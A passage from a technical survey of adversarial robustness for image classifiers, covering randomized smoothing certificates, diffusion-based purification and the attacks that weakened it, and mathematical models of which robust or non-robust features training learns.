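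Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier labels a noisy copy of the input correctly with probability p. If an attacker moves the input by an ℓ2 distance r, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. The question is how much this shift can lower the probability of a correct label.

It falls furthest if the base classifier's errors lie where the move adds the most probability relative to what was there before. That ratio increases steadily in the direction of the move. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, with all its errors on the far side. Only the noise along that one direction matters, and it has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of the noisy copies must fall short of the boundary, so the boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. After the move it is closer by r, and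 the probability of a correct label becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. An attack of size 0.5 can reduce the share of correct labels from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because the base classifier might be the worst case just described.

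The derivation holds for any base classifier, however fragile. Suppose the input is a single number near 5 or near −5, and the label is its sign. The base classifier returns the sign, except on stripes 0.001 wide, repeated every 0.01, where it returns the opposite. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can always reach a stripe, so the base classifier's robust error at that radius is 100%. But adding noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input onto a stripe only about 10% of the time, wherever the input is, so p is about 0.9 and the smoothed classifier is certifiably robust at a radius of about 0.64.

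With the noise fixed, the base classifier's answers on the noisy copies can be treated as features. Moving the input by 0.005 changes about 20% of these answers, because 10% of the copies leave a stripe and another 10% enter one. If the answers are +1 and −1 and the classes are balanced, the list of answers moves by 0.89 standard deviations. It therefore fails a tolerance of half a standard deviation on every input, although the vote never changes. When the classifier is split this way, smoothing is a counterexample to the internal reading.

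For pictures, the noise is far larger than the attack. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28. The base classifier therefore has to recognise very noisy pictures, which an ordinary network can't do, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. The smoothed classifier's robustness comes partly from the base classifier's accuracy under random noise and partly from the averaging.

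### How a certificate can be wrong

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of these 100,000 copies get the correct label, the limit is about 0.897, and the certified radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64.

An unlucky set of noisy copies can make p look higher than it is, and the certificate is then wrong. The probability of this is at most 0.001 for each picture, so 10,000 test pictures should produce no more than about ten false certificates on average.

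*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even this small rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. It also objects to the computation needed to run a network thousands or tens of thousands of times per picture.

The number of sampled copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which certifies a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius requires more copies or more noise, and more noise lowers accuracy.

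One can classify a picture without certifying it by using fewer copies and abstaining when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker may be able to increase these rates, because a perturbation within the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, even though it can't change which label is most common.

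### An off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier

Training the classifier on noisy pictures turned out to be unnecessary. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, use a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. In their ImageNet experiment, neither the diffusion model nor the classifier had been trained against attacks, and they did not change the weights of either model.

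The method adds noise to the picture, uses the diffusion model to make a single estimate of the clean picture, and gives that estimate to the classifier. It repeats this 10,000 times for each ImageNet picture and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
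|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At a radius of 0.5, the custom denoiser from 2020 had reached only 33%. At a radius of 3, Carlini and colleagues' method does worse than the best specially trained networks, which reach 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the diffusion model adds content that was not in the original image, and the classifier then gives the wrong label. In their examples, the usual many-step diffusion process made this worse because it produced sharper but less faithful pictures. However, a deterministic many-step method did better than a single step.

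On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is 63.0% at a radius of 0.5, or 65.5% after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. Part of this accuracy comes from extra data, because the classifier was first trained on a much larger collection of pictures. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% without fine-tuning. The system processes 825 pictures a second, so certifying one picture with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

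*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds on these classifiers, but chooses the amount of noise separately for each input. The highest recent certified accuracies are for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2% at the same radii.

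These figures aren't directly comparable with the ℓ2 results. Every perturbation with an ℓ1 size of 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, so an ℓ1 attacker has fewer options than an ℓ2 attacker with the same limit. The method also replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network, so its figures depend on how accurate that approximation is.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends considering certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy, because even a constant classifier is certified as robust at every radius.

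Carlini and colleagues' certificates show that substantial proven ℓ2 robustness is possible on real photographs without any adversarial training. The certificates don't cover the standard ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, which allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. Certified accuracy is already down to 35.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

### Cleaning the input before classifying it

Diffusion purification uses the same components without the vote. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the input, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise over many steps, and passes the result to a standard classifier. The classifier isn't robust, so any robustness has to come from the purifier, which is supposed to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the added noise.

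The paper reported that DiffPure was far more robust than earlier purification methods and adversarially trained networks. The tests used CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of celebrity faces, and included AutoAttack and attacks adapted to random defences. The paper also acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use.

*DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons DiffPure was hard to attack, and they have little to do with robustness. Gradients can vanish or explode during backpropagation through the purification steps, storing the calculation takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes from run to run, so an attack tuned to one draw of the noise may fail on the next.

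Attackers have standard ways around defences like this. They handle randomness by averaging gradients over several draws. If a step's gradient is hard to compute, they can run the step normally but compute gradients as if it left the picture unchanged, a shortcut called BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA works on some purifiers and not others. Blurring and JPEG compression leave a picture nearly unchanged, so the approximation is close. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean pictures, so the resulting gradients are a poor guide for the attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns against mistaking this effect, called gradient masking, for robustness.

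Better attacks followed. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) re-examined the existing tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. DiffAttack was designed to address the three difficulties and succeeded against diffusion purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) found that the adaptive tests of DiffPure were still insufficient and developed a stronger one. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) cites as a known result that attacks which take the defence into account had lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

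In that paper's own experiments, where an AI agent read web-shop pages, simpler methods of cleaning the input protected accuracy much less when the attacker knew about them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so these figures are imprecise, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

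Some of DiffPure's robustness is provable, because the smoothing theorem also covers randomized base classifiers. DiffPure starts by adding Gaussian noise, so we can treat everything after that as the base classifier. If a single run is correct with probability 90% and the noise has σ = 0.5, a run under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 is still correct with probability at least 61%. But the standard ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 size of 1.74, and the guaranteed probability then drops to 1.4%. Most of the robustness claimed at that size is therefore supported only by failed attacks, and the record of those attacks makes purification weak evidence for any of the four readings.

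### Features that move without limit

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (later retitled *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*), Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) study features with no stability. The attacker can move the feature vector any distance, but only within a random subspace, such as a random line through the original feature vector. The attacker knows the classifier, the input and the subspace, but can't choose the subspace.

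The first theorem is a negative result about any head that divides the whole feature space among two or more classes. For any small number η, there is at least one class where, for all but a share η of its inputs, moving far enough in a random direction produces a wrong label with probability at least 1/2 − η.

The proof uses an enormous ball around the origin of the feature space. At least one class occupies no more than half of it. The ball is almost centred on any input of that class, because the input is so close to the origin compared with the ball's radius. A random point in the ball has another label at least about half the time, and the attacker can reach that point by moving the input in its direction. Bending the boundary to protect one class exposes another. The attacker does even better against a flat boundary between two classes, because almost every line through the input crosses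 it in one direction or the other.

The second theorem allows the head to answer "don't know". The head finds the nearest training example in feature space and returns its label if the distance is at most τ. Otherwise it abstains. Let r be the distance from the input's features to the nearest training example of another class, m the number of training examples and n the number of features. If the attacker has one random line and τ is sufficiently small compared with r, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

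$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1}$$

for some constant c. To cause an error, the line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class, and in a high-dimensional space very few lines do. A direct geometric calculation for a single line allows c = 1. With 512 features, 50,000 training examples and τ equal to 0.9r, the probability is then at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the attacker has a random subspace of k dimensions, the exponent becomes n − k and the effective distance r shrinks by a factor of √(1 − k/n).

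Real features are less well separated. Balcan and colleagues tested the head on CIFAR-10 with 512 features from a network trained to place pictures of the same class close together. Against an attacker who could move the features along one random line, a linear head had a robust error of 100%. The abstaining head with τ = 2 gave wrong answers on 33.4% of pictures. Deleting training examples within a distance of 2 of another class reduced this error to 4.8%, and the head abstained on 3.3% of unaltered pictures. With features learned without labels, the head gave wrong answers on 3.1% of pictures but abstained on almost half of the unaltered ones.

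These error rates don't count abstentions under attack. An attacker who can move the features any distance can always force the head to abstain by moving them away from every training example. The classifier therefore has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition, which requires the correct label. The construction is a counterexample to the internal reading only if a robust classifier just has to avoid wrong answers. For classifiers that must answer, the first theorem supports the internal reading, but only for features that can move without limit.

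The random subspace is also very different from a real attack, in which the attacker uses gradients to choose the direction the features move. An attacker who could choose even one line in Balcan and colleagues' model would aim it at a training example of another class and succeed every time. There is no reason to expect a low-dimensional subspace either. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values to change and these networks have 512 features, so small changes to the picture may be able to move the features in every direction, in which case k equals n and the theorem guarantees nothing.

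Balcan and colleagues extend the result to subspaces that are not uniformly random, but the error bound grows in proportion to how concentrated their distribution is. The bound would be useless for a gradient attack, which aims at a particular target. They suggest the model may fit changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which involve few directions and aren't aimed at a specific class. The model is harsher than reality in one respect, because a real perturbation of limited size can't move the features infinitely far.

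### Are the averaged scores themselves robust features?

A defender of the internal reading can reply that smoothing does contain a robust feature map, namely the share p of noisy copies that get a particular label. Cohen and colleagues point to a later proof that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most r/σ when the input moves by r. It follows that an attack of size ε can change p by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

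This holds for every input, so the failure probability γ is zero. With σ = 0.5, p can move by at most 0.20 at a radius of 0.25 and by at most 0.38 at a radius of 0.5. If two classes are balanced and p is usually close to 0 or 1, its standard deviation is close to 0.5. The bound then guarantees that p moves by less than half a standard deviation, about 0.25, at the smaller radius but not at the larger one.

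The reply is correct for a head that receives the averaged score. It doesn't defend the internal reading for a head that receives the separate answers and averages them itself, since the striped example shows that those answers can fail on every input. The same applies to the boosted vote, where individual votes can change while the majority stays the same. The internal reading is therefore false as a claim about every way of splitting a classifier. Its defender could always move the split to after the averaging, but could then equally move it to the label, which is stable in any robust classifier.

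Purification is different because the purifier runs before the classifier. If it turns the attacked and original pictures into nearly the same picture, the standard classifier's features are also nearly the same, and the internal reading holds. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that purifiers rarely restore the original response and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation. The purified picture is then only partly stable, and the remaining perturbation enters a non-robust classifier. Purification refutes the internal reading only if the remaining changes move the features a lot without affecting the label, and the attacks on DiffPure don't test that.

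In an important sense, robust classification does not require learning robust features. In Carlini and colleagues' system, the network learned to remove random noise and recognise objects, but the stability of the score comes from a fixed averaging step that would work equally well on any network. Someone could still argue that the averaged score is partly learned, because it contains no information about the classes before training. But anyone who argues this gives up the claim that training has to find features that withstand attacks.

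The existence reading survives all four constructions, since each one that ends in a robust classifier also ends in a stable label.

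## Mathematical models of which features training learns

Boosting and smoothing can produce a robust classifier without searching for robust features, but adversarial training may still depend on finding them. Photographs are too complicated to prove whether it does, so researchers construct simpler data in which they control which features are robust, then prove which features a given learning algorithm finds.

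### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) uses a task with two equally common labels, −1 and +1. The first input value equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d values has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of μ times the label, where μ is about 3/√d. With d = 10,000, μ is 0.03, so one of these values alone is almost useless for predicting the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 within each class, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

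An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2μ, which is 0.06 here, can shift every weak value so that its mean matches the other class's. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The first value is always 1 or −1, so no attacker with a radius below 1 can change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{ordinary error}.$$

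This is because, after the attack, an input with label +1 and first value +1 has weak values distributed like those of the other class. It therefore looks exactly like an unaltered input with label −1 whose first value is wrong, and a classifier that labels one of them correctly mislabels the other. With p = 0.95, a correct first value is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common as a wrong one, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. An ordinary error of 1% limits robust accuracy to 19%. At an ordinary error of 5% the limit is 95%, and a classifier that returns the first value reaches it.

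Whether the weak values count as robust depends on the definition. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and moves by at most 0.06, so it passes the three-parameter test at a tolerance of half a standard deviation. It fails the correlation test because its correlation with the label changes from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak values fails both tests, since it also moves by 0.06 but has an overall standard deviation of only about 0.03. A head that receives the raw values therefore creates the fragile feature itself by adding up thousands of stable ones.

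A robust classifier for this task must use the first value. An attacker can give the weak values the same distribution in both classes by shifting them by only 0.03, so a classifier that ignores the first value has a robust accuracy of at most 50%.

A second theorem covers a linear classifier trained with the soft-margin support vector machine loss, for μ of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975. Minimising the average loss on unaltered inputs gives an accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the worst-case loss gives an accuracy of p with or without an attack. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the whole distribution, so more data would not make standard training robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the example and points out that robust training can look statistically inefficient because it discards features that predict the label.

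Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to features below a certain correlation. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by running standard training on only the well-correlated features. For linear classifiers on digits, adversarial training may therefore work mainly by selecting among existing features.

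### A network that learns the fragile features first

A linear classifier on raw inputs has no feature map to learn. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) studies a two-layer convolutional network on inputs made of many patches. Each class has one robust feature and one non-robust feature, which are directions in patch space. A few patches contain the robust feature at high strength, like the ears of a cat, and most contain the non-robust feature at low strength, like a faint texture. The attacker's perturbation radius is about as large as the non-robust feature's strength, so an attacker can replace that feature in a patch with another class's non-robust feature, but can only slightly weaken the robust one.

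The network can have weights that point along either the robust or the non-robust features, and ordinary error is close to zero in both cases. Robust error is close to zero with the robust features but close to 100% with the non-robust ones. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't favor either solution, and the outcome depends on which weights grow faster.

Near zero, the network's activation function is proportional to the cube of its input, so early in training each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square times the sum of its feature's cubed strengths over all patches. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has the robust feature at strength 2 and fifteen have the non-robust feature at strength 1, which gives sums of 8 and 15. If the two weights start equal and follow this rule, the robust weight has only just over doubled when the non-robust weight starts growing very quickly. The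 network then classifies the training data well, the gradients shrink, and the robust weight stays small.

Adversarial training begins the same way. But once the non-robust weight is large, the attack erases the non-robust feature from the training inputs, and its weight stops growing. With a radius of 1.2, the attack can only reduce the robust feature's strength from 2 to 0.8. By Li and Li's formula, this slows the growth of the robust weight to 0.4³, or about 6%, of its unattacked rate, which is still enough for it to overtake the non-robust weight. In the simulation, the change came at around epoch 150. Until then, the adversarially trained network had perfect ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

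In this model, training must learn the robust features to produce a robust classifier, because the attacker can overwrite everything else that identifies the class.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Li and Li cite earlier results for linear classifiers on two Gaussian clusters under ℓ2 attacks, where standard and adversarial training converge to the same robust classifier. In their own model, standard training fails to produce a robust classifier because the non-robust features are so dense. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks and an attack with a single gradient step.

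Li and Li report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number images, where standard training mainly learned non-robust features and adversarial training strengthened the robust ones. This check is partly circular because they measured robust features with images reconstructed from an adversarially trained network's representation, which other adversarially trained networks could be expected to recognise.

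### Cleaning features instead of replacing them

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give a different account of what adversarial training changes. In their model, each input combines only a few of many hidden directions. Standard training finds these directions, but each neuron's weights also accumulate a "dense mixture" of small amounts of many other directions, which adversarial training removes.

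Suppose a neuron responds fully to one direction and has a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. These small weights have almost no effect on ordinary data. If a natural input contains 25 of the other directions, each at strength 1 and with random signs, they change the neuron's input by only about 0.05. An attacker who changes all 10,000 directions by 0.01 each, with matching signs, changes the neuron's input by 1. That perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 1, a fifth of the length of the natural input. Without the small weights, it would barely affect the neuron. The attacker could still target the neuron's own direction, but that would affect only the few neurons that respond to it, whereas a dense perturbation can affect a large part of a network with small weights like these.

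In Li and Li's model, adversarial training makes the network rely on different features of the data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network keeps the features that standard training found, but adversarial training purifies them, so the weights represent them more cleanly. Both models support the reading of the claim that concerns training, but they differ in how much is wrong with the features a standard network learns. If purification is the main effect on real images, those features are already nearly right.

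In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training drops non-robust features because each one that an attacker flips adds to the loss, and because they interfere more with the other features. This is closer to Li and Li's account than to purification, since whole features disappear, but it is a hypothesis about experimental results, not a theorem.

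### Learning the robust feature and failing anyway

In adversarial distillation, a small "student" network trains on adversarial images to match the output probabilities of a robust "teacher". A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly.

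Researchers trained 60 robust models of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds. All 60 models of a small architecture, MobileNet-V2, failed on 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. All 60 models of the largest, a WideResNet, failed on only 1,559. Because the number falls so much with network size, most of the 8,979 images must contain robust features that small networks fail to use.

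Lee and Chung's mathematical model has two robust features. Most training inputs contain one that the student can learn, and a handful contain another that it can't represent. Every input also has patches of random noise. Adversarial training always teaches the student the learnable feature. Robust error goes to zero if all the training inputs contain that feature, but if a handful don't, it stays near one half or higher, even on test inputs that do contain the feature.

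The student soon fits the learnable inputs, and their gradients fade. The remaining gradients come from the few inputs it can't fit, and it can reduce their loss only by memorising their noise patches. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new input and overpower the robust feature. A teacher that is confident about the difficult inputs has the same effect as the true labels. An unsure teacher removes the pressure to memorise, and robust error goes to zero. Although the confident teacher harms the student, it may well be the more robust of the two teachers, because it can use a feature that the student can't.

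On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an unsure one across five distillation methods. The students' robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the unsure one. Robust accuracy fell from its peak during training by 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the unsure one.

The learnable feature is necessary in this model because nothing else in a test input identifies the class, but learning it does not guarantee robustness. Finding a robust feature inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network is robust, because the head may also rely on something fragile. The theorem is less realistic because it assumes that the attacker can alter only the patch containing the feature during training, so training never penalises the student for relying on memorised noise. A real attack during training would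 alter the noise patches too.

### Ordinary training can find the right features

In these models, adversarial training changes what the network's weights represent. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, describe a setting where this is unnecessary. The task is to predict a number y whose average depends on the input only through its components along k hidden directions, where k is much smaller than the number of input values d. If U is the matrix whose rows are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, the relevant features are the k numbers Ux. The predictor's adversarial risk is

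$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x')-y\big)^2\right].$$

Their first theorem assumes that y and Ux are jointly independent of the rest of the input. Then for any predictor f, some predictor that uses only Ux has an adversarial risk at least as low as f's. So the best features for ordinary prediction are also the best for robust prediction.

The proof replaces f with its average over the irrelevant part of the input. An attacker of f can always choose to change only the relevant part. Against that restricted attack, averaging can't raise the expected squared loss, because it removes variation unrelated to y. The averaged predictor ignores the irrelevant part, so an attacker gains nothing by changing it.

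The squared loss is convenient for this theorem but not essential. Instead of averaging over the irrelevant part, one can fix it at a single value. Averaged over the values that part takes in the data, the risk of the resulting predictors is at most the risk of f, so at least one of them does as well as f. This argument works for any loss, including robust error in classification.

The ℓ2 distance matters more. An ℓ2 perturbation splits into a relevant and an irrelevant part, neither longer than the whole. This isn't true for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ perturbation that moves Ux furthest usually changes the irrelevant part too, so an attacker who can't change that part may be much weaker.

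In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the distance used to limit the attacker. The label depends only on the first value and on the sum of the weak values divided by √d, and everything else is independent noise, so the independence assumption holds. With d = 10,000, the scaled sum has a mean of 3 or −3 and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can move it by at most 0.5, so its sign still gives a robust accuracy of 99.4%, better than the 95% from the supposedly robust first value. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict at this ℓ2 radius. On the same data, the ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can move the scaled sum by 6.

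Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues base a training method on the theorem. They train the first layer of a two-layer network in the ordinary way to find the hidden directions, freeze it, and then train the second layer against attacks. The number of examples this second stage needs doesn't depend on d. In simulations with 100 input values and a radius of 1, starting the first layer at the right direction gave a considerably lower error under attack than training all layers against attacks from a random start. Training all layers against attacks can apparently make it harder to find the few directions that matter.

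This result is consistent with the internal reading. The rows of U are orthonormal, so an attack of size at most ε moves Ux by at most ε, and the learned projection is stable. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, an attack of radius 0.2 moves each feature by at most a fifth of its standard deviation, and one of radius 1, as in the simulations, moves it by at most a full standard deviation. The result is also consistent with the learned reading, because the directions come from training. But it contradicts the further claim that only adversarial training can find suitable features.

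Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues allow some of the k features to be non-robust, in which case robust training of the second layer selects among them. A similar method did badly on photographs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with frozen features. However, their feature map was trained without labels, so it may have missed directions that ordinary supervised training would find.

### When robustness needs a more complicated feature

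In some tasks, a simple feature is enough for accuracy, but robustness requires a much more complicated one. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each input consists of a real number and a string of bits. The label is positive when the number is above a threshold, so a linear classifier makes no errors on unattacked inputs.

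Suppose each input contains a number and some bits, and the label depends on whether the number is above or below 0. The attacker can change each coordinate by just under 0.1 (the ℓ∞ radius). On half of the inputs, the number is within 0.1 of 0, so the attacker can push most of these numbers across 0. The label on these inputs also equals the parity of k particular bits, which is whether an odd number of them are 1. On the other half, the number is between 0.2 and 0.3 away from 0, and the parity gives the wrong label. A robust classifier uses the number if it is more than 0.1 away from 0 after the attack, and the parity otherwise. It can undo the attacker's changes to the bits by rounding each one to 0 or 1.

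No linear classifier can be robust here, because none can compute the parity of two or more bits. A polynomial needs degree k.

The example also fits poorly with the idea that data contain separate robust and non-robust features. The parity is perfectly stable but uncorrelated with the label, matching it on exactly half of the inputs. The sign of the number has perfect accuracy but a robust accuracy of only about 50%. Neither is useful alone against this attacker, but together they give a perfectly robust classifier. The existence reading still holds, but a search that tested each input feature separately would miss the robust combination.

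Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also added a faint pattern for each class to CIFAR-10 images. The patterns had a strength of 8/255, and the attacker's radius was 6/255. A network with standard training used only the patterns, while one with multi-step adversarial training also used the harder features of the original images. A network trained on single-step attacks used both until about epoch 8, when its loss became so curved that a single gradient step no longer found adversarial examples. It then went back to using only the patterns, and its robust accuracy fell to zero.

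### Robust features that no efficient learner can find

A robust feature may exist that no practical training method can learn. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, prove this for algorithms that use statistical queries. These algorithms request averages over the data distribution and receive them with a small error, without access to individual examples. Most common learning methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description, but nearest-neighbour classifiers do not.

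The inputs in this task mostly look like Gaussian noise. In a hidden subspace of a few dimensions, the two classes have well-separated distributions, so projecting onto that subspace gives a feature that withstands large ℓ2 perturbations. But these distributions share many moments (averages of powers and products) with Gaussian noise, so a learner that can only query averages over the data learns almost nothing about where the subspace is. A simple linear classifier is accurate on unperturbed inputs, but learning a classifier that withstands even a small attack takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

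As in the work of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, the robust feature here is a projection onto a few hidden directions. Their guarantee depends on ordinary training finding those directions. For ReLU networks with one hidden direction, the number of examples known to suffice grows like dˢ, where s is the lowest degree at which a polynomial in that direction correlates with y. The method is practical when s is 1 or 2 but impractical when s is large. A large s resembles the situation Bubeck and colleagues set up by matching moments.

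*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result from statistical-query algorithms to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. Inputs of one class are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and inputs of the other are a 1 followed by random bits, so the first bit gives the label. If an attacker sets that bit to 0 on every input, the classifier has to recognise the generator's output. A robust classifier exists because one with a secret key built in can do this, but no efficient learner can work out the key from examples.

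Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that this classifier runs efficiently only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits, because it tries every possible correction. They add error-correcting codes to construct tasks with an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. They also need only the weaker assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. In other tasks of theirs, robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently, so the existence reading is true there of a feature that is infeasible to compute.

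Conversely, their last theorem shows that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, then someone could use the task to build a one-way function and, under some further conditions, a form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification yielded cryptography. They suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient way to learn it probably exists but nobody has found it yet. The theorem only covers tasks that are hard to learn in a strict sense, where a single efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 isn't hard in that sense, since robust accuracies exceed 70%, but getting from there to 95% could still be hard.

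### How many examples a robust feature can take

Besides computing time, the number of training examples needed can be an obstacle. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists but learning it takes a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d. The first d − 1 input values are random signs, +1 or −1. A fixed rule, chosen at random from all possible rules, assigns a label to each string of signs. The last input value is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

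A classifier that reads the last value is always right when there is no attack. An attacker can set that value to zero, and the classifier then has to use the rule to get the label from the other values. Since the rule is random, the labels of the strings in the training data give no information about the labels of other strings. With 23 input values, there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, strings of signs, and 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, any learner is right half the time on average, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%.

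Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed when inputs have values between 0 and 1. If some classifier has no robust error at a given ℓ∞ radius, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99% robust accuracy at half that radius, given enough examples. For CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, the bound at a radius of 8/255 is about 10⁴⁶²⁵ examples.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that whenever a robust classifier exists, it can be learned from relatively few examples. Their bound is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, so with 2ᵈ candidates it is proportional to d. This is consistent with Prach and Lampert's theorem, which allows every possible rule on 2²² strings. That gives 2 to the power of 4.2 million candidates, whose logarithm is in the millions. The two groups disagree about how many rules one has to consider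 for real pictures. Bubeck and colleagues show that the number is manageable if a neural network of moderate size could generate the pictures of each class. If that holds for photographs, random rules are a poor model of them.

### From invented data to photographs

The hardness theorems use invented tasks as counterexamples to the claim that efficient training can find a robust classifier whenever one exists. These results depend on assumptions about the algorithm or about cryptography. They are not evidence that photographs are hard in the same way, which would require showing that photographs have the relevant property.

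CIFAR-10 has faint features that predict the label well, like the last value in the invented task. Prach and Lampert looked for them by sorting the 3,072 directions of pixel space by how much the images vary along them, and removing the 512 with the most variation. Only about 2% of the variance was left, but a standard network trained on the remainder still reached about 85% accuracy. The 1,024 directions with the least variation contain 0.02% of the variance, which is too little for any robust classification, but they still allowed 39% accuracy.

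Prach and Lampert also looked for strong features that are hard to generalise from. The 16 directions with the most variation contain 72% of the variance. A standard network trained on these alone correctly classified at least 99% of the training pictures but only about 43% of the test pictures. When they combined these 16 directions with the faint ones and left out everything in between, standard training reached 86% accuracy and robust training only 35%. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real pictures, though much more mildly than in the theorem.

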